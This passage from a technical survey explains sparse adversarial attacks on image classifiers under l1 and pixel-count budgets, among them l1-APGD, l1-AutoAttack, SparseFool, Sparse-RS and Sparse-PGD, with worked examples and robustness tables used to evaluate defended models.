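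Tramèr and Boneh ran SLIDE for up to 1,000 steps on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With a suitable share of coordinates updated at each step, it reached a much higher loss than single-coordinate PGD. It was also nearly as strong as EAD. At an l1 budget of 2000/255, or about 7.8, both attacks left an l1-trained CIFAR-10 network with 66.6% accuracy. On an l∞-trained network, EAD was slightly stronger, leaving 17.6% accuracy compared with 19.4% for SLIDE.

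SLIDE's main weakness is that it moves a fixed share, s, of the coordinates at each step. Croce and Hein tried five values of s on twelve CIFAR-10 classifiers. The default of 1% worked best on eight of them, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A bad choice can make a model look much more robust than it is. One l∞-trained model had a robust accuracy of 14.2% when s was 1%, but appeared to have 59.4% when s was 10%.

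### A Frank-Wolfe attack that needs no projection

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, considered projection too complicated when the box cuts off the l1 ball, and avoided it with the Frank-Wolfe method. At step t, their attack computes the gradient, finds the image x̂ₜ that would be best if the loss were linear, and moves part of the way there:

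$$x^{(t)} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)x^{(t-1)} + \frac{1}{t}\,\hat{x}_t.$$

The target x̂ₜ comes from the greedy rule with the box constraint, which Kang and colleagues used two years before Croce and Hein analysed it. The allowed set is convex, so a weighted average of two allowed images is also allowed and needs no projection.

These weights make the final image the unweighted average of all the greedy solutions. The first step discards the random starting point, and the fiftieth can move the image only a fiftieth of the way to its target. Tramèr and Boneh found the attack far weaker than SLIDE and suspected that this step schedule was the cause. Shrinking steps suit convex problems, but on a network's loss they give the early steps too much influence and may leave the attack at a poor local maximum.

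Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, tested whether newer variants of Frank-Wolfe outperform the plain method. Their largest l1 budget on CIFAR-10 was 64/255, about a fiftieth of the usual 12. Ten steps of the plain method cut a ResNet-56's accuracy from 94.37% to 92.08% and changed 2.8 coordinates on average. Adding momentum gave 92.13%, and adding away steps, which can undo earlier choices, gave 92.10%. PGD changed almost every coordinate but lowered accuracy only to 94.19%.

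The variants brought no gain, and extremely sparse attacks can work at tiny budgets. However, the comparison is of little use for judging attacks at a budget of 12, because it did not include SLIDE or any later l1 attack. The results for a vision transformer are also unreliable, because the entry for ten steps of the plain method repeats the ResNet-56 figures digit for digit, although five steps had barely affected the transformer.

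### Projecting onto the ball and the box together

SLIDE first projects onto the l1 ball and then clips the result to the box. The clipped point always satisfies both constraints, but it can leave much of the l1 budget unused.

For the earlier image x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.5, a gradient step might lead to u = (1.6, 1.0, 0.2). The changes from x are 0.7, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.2. Projecting onto the ball reduces the two nonzero changes by 0.35 each, to 0.35 and 0.15, and gives (1.25, 0.65, 0.2). Clipping to the box then lowers the first coordinate to 1, so it changes by only 0.1 instead of 0.35. This leaves 0.25 of the budget unused, although it could have gone to the second coordinate.

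The exact projection takes the box into account from the start. Write aᵢ = |uᵢ − xᵢ| for the change that the step asks for, rᵢ for the room in that direction, and wᵢ for the change that survives. The nearest allowed point minimises ½Σ(aᵢ − wᵢ)², where each wᵢ lies between 0 and rᵢ and the total is at most ε. Now charge a price λ for each unit of budget. Each coordinate can then be settled separately, by minimising ½(aᵢ − wᵢ)² + λwᵢ. The minimum is at aᵢ − λ, or at the nearer end of the range if that falls outside it:

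$$w_i = \max\big(0,\; \min(a_i-\lambda,\; r_i)\big).$$

This soft threshold is the shrink-and-clip rule that Shirian and colleagues used for their capped attacks, except that only the box sets the ceiling.

Shirian and colleagues find λ by bisection, whereas Croce and Hein find it by sorting. As λ rises, coordinate i stays at its ceiling until λ reaches aᵢ − rᵢ, then decreases at the same rate as λ increases, reaching zero at λ = aᵢ. The total is therefore piecewise linear in λ, with slope changes only at these 2d values. The algorithm sorts the values and moves up from λ = 0, tracking the number M of coordinates that are shrinking, since the total falls by M per unit of λ. When it reaches the segment where the total crosses ε, a single division gives λ. Sorting takes most of the time, on the order of d log d operations, the same as for the ball alone.

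In the example, the total at λ = 0 is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which is 0.1 over the budget. Raising λ from 0 shrinks only the second change, because the first stays at its ceiling until λ passes 0.6. Setting λ = 0.1 therefore gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole budget.

| Method | Result | l1 budget used | Euclidean distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact projection | (1.0, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.61 |
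| Ball first, then clipping | (1.0, 0.65, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Clipping first, then ball | (0.95, 0.95, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Reversing the two stages uses the full budget here, but it still misses the nearest point.

Croce and Hein prove that projecting onto the l1 ball and then clipping never gives a perturbation with a larger l1 norm than the exact projection does. They also simulated attack steps on random images. When a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, projecting and then clipping gave a point far inside the ball, while the exact projection stayed on its surface. SLIDE changes 31 coordinates at a time on CIFAR-10, so large parts of the allowed set were hard for it to reach. Replacing only the projection slightly strengthened both SLIDE and another l1 version of PGD by Maini and colleagues.

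### l1-APGD: adapting the step to the search

Even with exact projection, an attack must choose how many coordinates to change at each step. At a budget of 12, the best linear step changes about 25 coordinates, which is too few for quick progress in 100 steps. Changing many more makes the perturbation hard to refine later. Croce and Hein's l1-APGD starts by changing many coordinates per step and changes fewer as the search goes on. The user chooses only the budget and the number of steps.

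The attack begins with an update share of 0.2 and a step size η equal to ε. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image and select the share s of coordinates with the largest absolute entries.
2. Move each selected coordinate in the direction of its gradient's sign. All move by the same amount, and the moves add up to η.
3. Apply the exact projection, and store the image if its loss is the highest so far.

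After every 4% of the steps, the attack adjusts both settings. It counts the coordinates that differ from the original in the best image found so far, divides by 1.5, and makes the next steps move that many. If x_best is the best image, the new share is

$$s_{\text{new}} = \frac{\|x_{\text{best}}-x\|_0}{1.5\,d}.$$

The step size η depends on how much the share has changed. If the new share is at least 95% of the old one, the support has stopped shrinking, and the attack divides η by 1.5 to search more finely, with a minimum of ε/10. Otherwise, η returns to ε and the search resumes from the best image. Large steps are worth trying again because sparser steps can reach parts of the allowed set that broader ones cannot.

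On CIFAR-10 with ε = 12 and 100 steps, the attack makes these adjustments every four steps. Each of the first four steps moves 614 coordinates by about 0.02 each, or five brightness levels. If the best image then differs from the original in 600 coordinates, the next steps move 400, about two thirds of 614, so the step size stays at 12 and the attack restarts from the best image. If the best image instead differs in 900 coordinates, the next steps move 600, which is 98% of 614, and the step size drops to 8.

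A second version of the attack starts with a budget larger than ε. The highest losses probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where the budget is used up and many coordinates are either unchanged or at the edge of the box. Such points are hard to reach from within the set, but they lie inside any larger l1 ball. The attack therefore spends 30% of its steps at a budget of 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack projects its current result onto the smaller set and continues from there. Only images from the last phase count, but that phase starts in a region where the loss is already high.

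On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, 25 steps of the single-budget version gave lower robust accuracies than 100 steps of SLIDE or of Maini and colleagues' PGD. Croce and Hein then compared the three-budget version with seven other attacks on twelve classifiers, allowing 100 steps for most of the white-box attacks. The three-budget version gave the lowest robust accuracy on eleven of them, by 0.5 to 5.3 percentage points. The exception was a classifier with gradient masking.

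### Square Attack: random search without gradients

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack for l2 and l∞ budgets. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it lowers the classifier's output score for the correct class relative to the highest score for any wrong class.

In Croce and Hein's l1 version, each proposal moves budget from one randomly chosen square window of the image to another. In each colour channel, the attack erases the perturbation in the first window and gives the freed budget to the second, along with a third of any unused part of ε. In the second window, it blends the existing perturbation with a fixed pattern whose sign is random. The windows get smaller as the search goes on.

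The original attack clips each proposal to the box, which worked badly under l1. Croce and Hein instead multiply the whole perturbation by 3 and then apply the exact projection, which makes the perturbation sparser. For example, if the changes are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the budget is 0.5, and the box is wide enough not to matter, tripling gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The projection then subtracts 0.4 from each and sets negative results to 0, which leaves 0.5, 0 and 0.

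With 5,000 queries per image, Square Attack beat two other black-box methods on all twelve classifiers. It reduced the accuracy of an l∞-trained model from 88.7% to 28.0%, compared with 57.6% for the Pointwise Attack (a method first built for l0) and 69.3% for ZO-ADMM, which estimates gradients from queries. On models without gradient masking, Square Attack is still much weaker than a good white-box attack such as l1-APGD, which reduced the same model's accuracy to 8.0%.

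### The l1-AutoAttack ensemble

Different attacks break different images, so Croce and Hein combined four of them into l1-AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

- l1-APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with five runs of 100 steps;
- l1-APGD on a targeted loss built from ratios of logit differences, also with five runs of 100 steps (rescaling all the logits does not affect this loss);
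- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and steps towards it, run against nine wrong classes;
- the l1 Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The attack's settings are all fixed, so it doesn't need tuning for each defence and can't be weakened by bad tuning. In 2021 Croce and Hein used it to re-evaluate published CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 12, on 1,000 test images each. The table below shows seven of their twelve models. Five have a robust accuracy previously reported by their developers: one from Kim and colleagues, one from Xu and Yang, one from Madaan and colleagues, and two from Maini and colleagues. The other two are Croce and Hein's own l1-trained model and Xiao and colleagues' gradient-masking model, described earlier. The l1-APGD column combines both losses. The last column combines five attacks from outside the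 ensemble: EAD, SLIDE, the Pointwise Attack, and the minimum-norm attacks ALMA and B&B.

| Model | Clean | Reported | l1-APGD | FAB | Square | Ensemble | Five other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 81.9 | 81.18 | 15.4 | 22.2 | 36.0 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Xu and Yang | 83.8 | 59.63 | 7.7 | 17.7 | 32.0 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 82.0 | 55.0 | 51.9 | 54.7 | 62.8 | 51.9 | 51.8 |
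| Maini and colleagues, average loss | 84.6 | 54.0 | 46.8 | 59.5 | 68.4 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| Maini and colleagues, worst-case steps | 82.1 | 53.0 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.4 | – | 27.2 | 78.6 | 20.2 | 16.9 | 20.2 |
| Croce and Hein | 87.1 | – | 60.3 | 65.9 | 71.8 | 60.3 | 59.7 |

The largest corrections lowered robust accuracy from 81.18% to 15.1% and from 59.63% to 7.6%. The first was measured on a copy of the model, which Croce and Hein retrained with the published code because Kim and colleagues could not share the original. The copy matched the original's reported robust accuracy under the original test, but not its clean accuracy. Both models had been trained for l∞ robustness. The three models trained against l1, l2 and l∞ attacks together lost only 3 to 7 points.

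On most models, adding FAB and Square Attack to l1-APGD lowers accuracy by a few tenths of a point at most. Square Attack is included for models that mask their gradients, such as that of Xiao and colleagues, although the masking in that model was incomplete. SLIDE with ten restarts reduced the model's accuracy to 22.5%, and l1-APGD reduced it to 27.2%. The full ensemble reduced it to 16.9%, lower than any single member did, so gradient-based attacks succeeded on some images where Square Attack failed.

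In the original tests, the five outside attacks together found a lower robust accuracy than the ensemble on four of the twelve models, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, with more than twice the computation. On Croce and Hein's own model, B&B alone lowered robust accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 60.3% for the ensemble. Croce and Hein suggest that the model had slightly overfitted to l1-APGD, which had generated its training examples. B&B searches quite differently from l1-APGD, starting from an image of another class and following the decision boundary towards the original. It is also slower, taking 3,612 seconds to run 100 steps on 1,000 ImageNet images, about 14 times as long as l1-APGD.

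These gaps are small compared with the errors the ensemble corrected, but a model trained on one of the ensemble's attacks also needs testing with a different attack.

### Measuring accuracy at every budget

l1-AutoAttack is still the standard comparison for l1 robustness, usually at ε = 12 on CIFAR-10. But there is no l1 ranking on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, which uses AutoAttack for l2 and l∞ only. A single budget also gives an incomplete picture, because one model may be more robust at ε = 12 and another at ε = 20. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in an l2 ranking when the budget varied.

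Minimum-norm attacks don't require choosing a budget. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on three images with perturbations of l1 norm 4, 10 and 12. The measured robust accuracy is then 100% for budgets below 4, two thirds from 4 up to 10, one third from 10 up to 12, and zero from 12 upward. One run per image gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas l1-AutoAttack needs a new run for each one.

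To compare attacks over the whole curve, Cinà and colleagues measure the area under it, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The true minimum is unknown, so they use the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool found for each image. The optimality of attack a is

$$\frac{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho_0\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}},$$

where ρ₀ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which the pool's combined curve reaches zero, and A the area under a curve up to ε₀. If the pool's best sizes for the three images are 4, 8 and 12, the combined curve has an area of 8, the average of the three. The attack in the example has an area of 26/3 ≈ 8.67, and its optimality is (12 − 8.67)/(12 − 8) ≈ 83%. An attack that always matched the pool would score 100%.

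Cinà and colleagues applied this to 102 implementations of 20 attacks and gave each the same maximum number of queries, counting every forward and backward pass through the network. They found five programming errors, and some implementations of the same attack gave clearly different results. An evaluator should therefore check the code as well as which attack was used.

#### The 2026 ensembles

In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues used the same measure to build ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack adds the most optimality per query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the ensembles using 17 robust CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models and tested them on 13 others.

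The largest l1 ensemble uses three quarters of its queries for a new minimum-norm version of l1-APGD. This version keeps the sparse sign steps, the exact projection and the adaptive share, but gives each image its own budget. The budget starts at an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary, based on the largest absolute gradient entry, because that entry limits how much one unit of l1 change can raise a linear loss. When the attack succeeds, it lowers the budget towards the norm of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it raises the budget. The remaining queries go to FMN, which adjusts its budget in a similar way, and to PDPGD, which uses shrinkage steps like EAD's but adjusts the weight of misclassification during the run.

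Over the whole curve, the 12,000-query l1 ensemble had a higher optimality than l1-AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models and equalled it on the other. With 4,000 queries, the ensemble did at least as well as l1-AutoAttack on eight models. The comparison somewhat favours the new ensembles, because the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as they do. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between its results at ten budgets.

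The ensembles have a smaller advantage in robust accuracy at a single budget, a measure that does not depend on the reference curve. At ε = 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat l1-AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models, with an average improvement of 0.6 points. However, l1-AutoAttack used 219 to 3,682 queries per image on these models. The 4,000-query ensemble, which is closer to that query count, gave a lower robust accuracy than l1-AutoAttack on two models. l1-AutoAttack is therefore still the more query-efficient choice for a single figure at a standard budget, while the new ensembles are better for a full curve.

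Full curves also make it possible to rank models without choosing a single budget. Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that matches the most robust real model on each image. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 models, an l1-trained model by Jiang and colleagues scored highest under l1, at 81.9%. An l2-trained model came second at 64.1%, and a model trained against l1, l2 and l∞ together came third at 60.0%. No l∞-trained model scored above 31.6%.

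The pool contains only white-box attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot properly evaluate defences that hide their gradients. A model like that of Xiao and colleagues could appear far more robust than it is. Until the pool includes a black-box attack, evaluators should run the l1 Square Attack alongside these ensembles.

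## Attacks that change a limited number of pixels

An attacker who can change at most k pixels has to choose which pixels to change and what colour to give each. Ordinary PGD can optimise the colours but not the choice of pixels, because a pixel is either changed or not, so the attacker cannot move gradually from one set of pixels to another.

An attacker can try every possible change only when very few pixels may be altered. Suppose the attacker considers only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image then gives 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 candidates, which is easy to check. Changing two pixels gives about 34 million. For 20 pixels, there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 pixels and 8²⁰ ≈ 10¹⁸ ways to colour each set, which gives roughly 6 × 10⁵⁹ candidates. Modas and colleagues point out that minimising the number of changed pixels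 leads to NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm is efficient in every case.

Practical attacks therefore search only a small part of the possible changes. Some change at most k pixels, for a fixed k, while others look for the fewest pixel changes that fool the classifier.

### Building up from single changes

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) described an early greedy attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes the most useful change at each step. It uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every class's output with respect to every input coordinate. To push an image towards a target class, JSMA rejects any coordinate whose increase would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains. It then changes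 the most influential of the rest, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats.

JSMA cannot undo a poor early choice, and it is slow on large images. The usual implementation scores pairs of coordinates, and an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates has about 11 billion pairs. Modas and colleagues left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests for this reason.

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced CornerSearch, a black-box attack that tries several pixel changes together instead of settling on one at a time. It first tests all eight extreme colours at every pixel and ranks these single-pixel changes by how far each one moves the classifier towards a wrong class. It then combines changes drawn at random from the top 100, favouring those ranked higher, and gradually increases the number until the label changes. On one CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch changed a median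 of 2 pixels, compared with 47 for JSMA. But the ranking alone takes 8 queries per pixel, or about 400,000 for an ImageNet image.

### SparseFool: a flat boundary and an l1 stand-in

SparseFool, the attack of Modas and colleagues, makes the problem easier in two ways. It minimises the l1 norm instead of the count, and it treats the boundary between two classes as flat. Each round works as follows:

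1. Run DeepFool, a fast l2 attack, to find a nearby point on the decision boundary.
2. At that point, subtract the gradient of the original class's score from that of the new class. The result, w, is perpendicular to the boundary and defines its flat approximation.
3. Move the coordinate with the largest |wᵢ| until the image reaches the flat boundary. If the coordinate hits 0 or 1 first, leave it there and continue with the next largest.

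The real boundary is curved, so the label may not have changed by the end of a round. If it hasn't, the attack starts another round from the new image.

SparseFool's third step reuses the greedy rule for l1 budgets, which does not always change the fewest pixels. For example, suppose the linear loss for the earlier greyscale image x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), with w = (5, 3, 1), has to rise by 1.5 to reach the boundary. SparseFool first raises the steepest pixel by 0.1, which gains 0.5, then raises the second by about 0.33 to gain the remaining 1.0. Turning only the second pixel white would also have gained 1.5, with a slightly larger l1 norm.

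The step does stay within the box, which turned out to be essential. Modas and colleagues first tried an l1 version of DeepFool without the box constraint. It fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image while changing only 0.037% of the pixels on average. After they clipped the results to valid colours, only 13% of the images still fooled the network.

SparseFool clearly improved on JSMA. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it fooled the classifier on every image while changing a median of 1.1% and 1.3% of the pixels, compared with 2.3% and 3.9% for JSMA. It also ran 13 to 18 times faster than JSMA. The one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search, changed only 0.15% and 0.2% of the pixels but took over 100 seconds per image, while SparseFool took less than one.

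SparseFool does much worse under a strict pixel budget, which it was not designed for. When Zhong and Liu cut its perturbations to 20 pixels, four l∞-trained CIFAR-10 models kept 49 to 55% accuracy, compared with 5 to 7% under the best attacks.

### PGD₀: keeping the k most valuable changes

PGD₀, also by Croce and Hein, is a version of projected gradient descent that limits how many pixels change. It takes a gradient step on the whole image, then replaces the result with the nearest image that differs from the original in at most k pixels.

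Although the allowed set is not convex, this projection is exact and cheap. Let zᵢ be the colour of pixel i in u after clipping to the box. If the attack keeps the change to this pixel, the squared distance from u is ‖uᵢ − zᵢ‖². If it restores the original colour, the squared distance is ‖uᵢ − xᵢ‖². Keeping the change therefore saves

$$\phi_i = \|u_i-x_i\|_2^2 - \|u_i-z_i\|_2^2,$$

and the nearest allowed image keeps the k pixels with the largest savings.

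For example, suppose a step takes the greyscale image (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) to u = (1.6, 1.0, 0.2), and k = 1. The first pixel moved further, but clipping cuts it to 1, so keeping its change reduces the squared distance to u by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The second pixel needs no clipping, and keeping its change reduces the squared distance by 0.25. The projection therefore returns (0.9, 1.0, 0.2).

After each step, PGD₀ returns every pixel outside the chosen k to its original colour. One of these pixels can replace a chosen one only by making up the whole difference between them in a single step. Zhong and Liu found that PGD₀ often gets stuck as a result. At a budget of 20 pixels, it left the four l∞-trained models with 21 to 29% accuracy.

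### σ-zero: a smooth count

Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of changed coordinates directly, because the count stays constant almost everywhere and then jumps. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced it with a smooth function,

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

With the paper's setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 of a coordinate, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The penalty therefore pushes small changes towards zero but hardly affects large ones.

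The attack minimises the sum of a classification loss and this count divided by the number of coordinates. While the label is correct, the loss equals the correct class's lead in logits plus 1. Once the label is wrong, the loss is zero, leaving only the count to minimise. The attack thus alternates between fooling the classifier and removing changes, and unlike EAD, it doesn't need to search for a weight between the two goals.

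A smooth penalty leaves many changes close to zero but not exactly zero, so each step also sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3 and rises slightly whenever the current image fools the classifier, which removes more changes. It falls otherwise. The attack returns the successful image with the fewest changed coordinates.

In tests on 18 models, Cinà and colleagues found that σ-zero outperformed the competing minimum-norm attacks in success rate, sparsity and speed. But σ-zero counts each colour value separately, so three changes in one pixel count the same as one change in each of three pixels. This puts it at a disadvantage when an evaluation counts changed pixels.

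### Sparse-RS: random swaps

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradients. The attack starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step, it restores some of the changed pixels to their original colours and changes the same number of new ones, again at random. It keeps the new image only if the loss has improved. The number of pixels swapped per step shrinks over time. In a typical run on a robust model with k = 20, it falls from 16 to one.

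Every candidate changes k pixels, the maximum allowed, and gives them the most extreme colours, on the assumption that larger changes fool a classifier sooner. Each swap keeps the number of changed pixels at k, so candidates always stay within the limit.

This simple search beat attacks that had full access to the network. On an ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50, with a budget of 50 pixels (0.1% of the image), the share of images misclassified after each attack was:

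| Attack | Access | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, adapted to cross-entropy | white-box | 39.6% |
| PGD₀ | white-box | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch, 600,000 queries | black-box | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS, 10,000 queries | black-box | 95.8% |

Croce and colleagues think the black-box attack beat the white-box attacks because the latter rely on continuous optimisation, which works poorly on a discrete set of choices. Such a result normally suggests gradient masking, but this network had no defence that could hide its gradients.

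Random search is less useful when time is short. Zhong and Liu found that it performs far worse than their own gradient-based attack when both have fewer than about 1,000 steps.

### Sparse-PGD: separate updates for pixels and colours

Zhong and Liu designed Sparse-PGD to use gradients without losing track of the pixels outside the current selection. They write the perturbation as a product,

$$\delta = p \odot m,$$

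where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The array p stores a colour change for every pixel in the image, whether or not the pixel is in use. The mask m is 1 for the k pixels in use and 0 for all others.

A gradient step cannot change a mask of zeros and ones by a small amount, so the attack keeps a continuous mask m̃ that gives each pixel a score of any value. The sigmoid function σ(·) converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1, and the attack selects the k pixels with the highest values for the mask. Unlike PGD₀, the attack keeps the scores of unselected pixels between steps, so the score of a pixel just outside the selection can rise gradually until the pixel is selected.

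From random starting values for p and m̃, each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ at the current image.
2. Move the stored colour changes by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip them so that the resulting colours are valid.
3. Compute a direction for the scores, scale it to length 1, and add a multiple of it to m̃. On CIFAR-10 the multiple is 8.
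4. Put the k highest-scoring pixels in the mask and test the new image. Stop if the classifier gets it wrong.
5. If the mask has stayed the same for three steps in a row, replace all the scores with new random ones.

The colour update is the familiar l∞ method, since the colours only have to stay inside a box. The score update needs an approximation. Selecting the top k has no useful derivative, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the selection as it was. Zhong and Liu therefore leave the selection out when they differentiate. For pixel i, summing over its three colours c, this gives

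$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde m_i} \approx \sigma'(\tilde m_i)\sum_c g_{ic}\,p_{ic}.$$

The sum is a linear estimate, based on the gradient, of how much the loss would rise if the attack switched the pixel on with its stored colour. The pixel's score therefore rises when this estimate is positive.

#### Projected and unprojected gradients

Zhong and Liu use two versions of the colour update. The projected gradient is g ⊙ m, which is zero outside the mask, so the update changes the stored colours of only the k pixels in use. The unprojected gradient is g ⊙ σ(m̃). The sigmoid is always positive and the update uses only the gradient's sign, so this version changes the stored colours of all 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

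Neither version is better on every model. The projected version refines the colours of the currently selected pixels, but a newly selected pixel may start with a poor colour. The unprojected version updates the colours of pixels that are not yet selected, which helps the attack explore other selections.

#### Redrawing the mask

When the scores differ widely, the selected pixels can stop changing because no single step is large enough to reorder the scores. Redrawing the scores lets the selection change again while keeping the stored colours. Zhong and Liu measured the effect of each component on an l1-trained CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 20 pixels. Accuracy was 49.4% under PGD₀ without restarts. Splitting the perturbation into colours and a binary mask weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 58.0%. Accuracy fell to 33.9% with the continuous mask and to 18.1% with redrawing. Nearly all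 the improvement therefore comes from how the attack chooses pixels.

The same method can also select whole shapes, such as patches, rows or other patterns. It then assigns a score to each possible position of the shape, and selecting a position selects every pixel in the shape. A single 5 × 5 patch cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 93.9% to 1.7%.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu combined their attack, Sparse-PGD, with the random search attack Sparse-RS to make sparse-AutoAttack, now the standard test for pixel budgets. It runs Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, then with the projected gradient, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 steps each. Each attack runs only on images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Zhong and Liu left out the adaptive step sizes, momentum and special loss of the original AutoAttack because they did not improve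 the attack under a pixel budget.

The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at k = 20. Zhong and Liu trained the last two models, sAT and sTRADES, against Sparse-PGD.

| Model | Clean | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l∞-trained (Gowal and colleagues) | 87.4 | 25.2 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
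| l2-trained (Sehwag and colleagues) | 89.8 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
| l1-trained (Croce and Hein) | 80.7 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| sAT | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES | 89.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Sparse-PGD is the stronger attack on the l1- and l2-trained models, while Sparse-RS is stronger on the other robust models. The difference is very large for sAT, whose robust accuracy would appear to be about 75% if an evaluator ran only gradient-based attacks. Zhong and Liu call this gradient masking and attribute it to the non-convex budget, because projection often moves the perturbation in a very different direction from the gradient.

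### Why a full pixel change defeats the gradient

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives a more specific explanation. It treats every attack in this family as a local search, which proposes a new candidate from the current pixels and colours, then decides whether to accept it. Sparse-PGD relies too much on the gradient, because it accepts every candidate the gradient suggests, even if the loss gets worse. Sparse-RS accepts only improvements, but it proposes candidates without using the gradient, which would help at that step.

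The gradient is a poor guide here because changing a pixel completely is a large step. Let M be the margin, the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so that the attack succeeds when M falls below zero. If a pixel has gradient g and changes by v, the linear prediction for the change in margin is Σ g_c v_c. The paper proves that

$$\Big|\Delta M - \sum_c g_c v_c\Big| \le \frac{\lambda C}{2},$$

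where C is the number of colour values per pixel, usually 3, and λ measures how quickly the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes.

This is because, if the change is made gradually, the gradient has changed by at most λt‖v‖ after a fraction t of it. The margin's rate of change therefore differs from the prediction by at most λt‖v‖². The average of this bound over t from 0 to 1 is λ‖v‖²/2. No colour value can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

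Under the usual l∞ budget, a colour value changes by at most 8/255, about 1/32 of its full range. Compared with a full-range change, the predicted gain is about 32 times smaller, but the error bound is about 1,000 times smaller because it depends on the square of the change. Linear predictions that work well for l∞ attacks can therefore be useless for attacks that change whole pixels.

#### 300 steps or 70 million

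A simplified model shows how much the acceptance rule matters when the gradient is uninformative. Suppose an attack can change up to 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, 50 of the 1,024 are helpful, and the attack succeeds once it has selected 10 helpful ones.

An attack that accepts every candidate is in effect testing one unrelated selection after another. The chance that a given selection contains at least 10 helpful pixels is at most

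$$\binom{20}{10}\Big(\frac{50}{1024}\Big)^{10} \approx 1.4\times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 70 million.

Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. With j helpful pixels already selected, a swap improves the selection if it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful pixels still outside. The expected number of steps is therefore

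$$\sum_{j=0}^{9}\frac{20\times 1004}{(20-j)(50-j)} \approx 20.1 + 21.6 + \dots + 44.5 \approx 300.$$

The second attack is so much faster because it keeps every helpful pixel it finds. The model assumes that the effects of separate pixels add up, which the paper found to be nearly true. The effect of a swap and the sum of the separate effects of adding and removing a pixel had a correlation of at least 0.95 on every classifier tested.

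### What the gradient is good for

The paper does not estimate λ, and real networks are only piecewise smooth, so the bound does not show how reliable gradients are in practice. The researchers measured this reliability by running a search on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet models, pausing it before steps 100 and 1,000, and comparing the gradient's predictions with the true effect of adding or removing individual pixels. They drew five rules from the results.

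An attack should use only the true loss to decide whether to accept a change. Before step 1,000, the correlation between the effect of adding a pixel predicted from the gradient and the true effect was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 models and −0.21 to 0.04 on the ImageNet models. On sAT and sTRADES, the correlation was negative, so the gradient was misleading.

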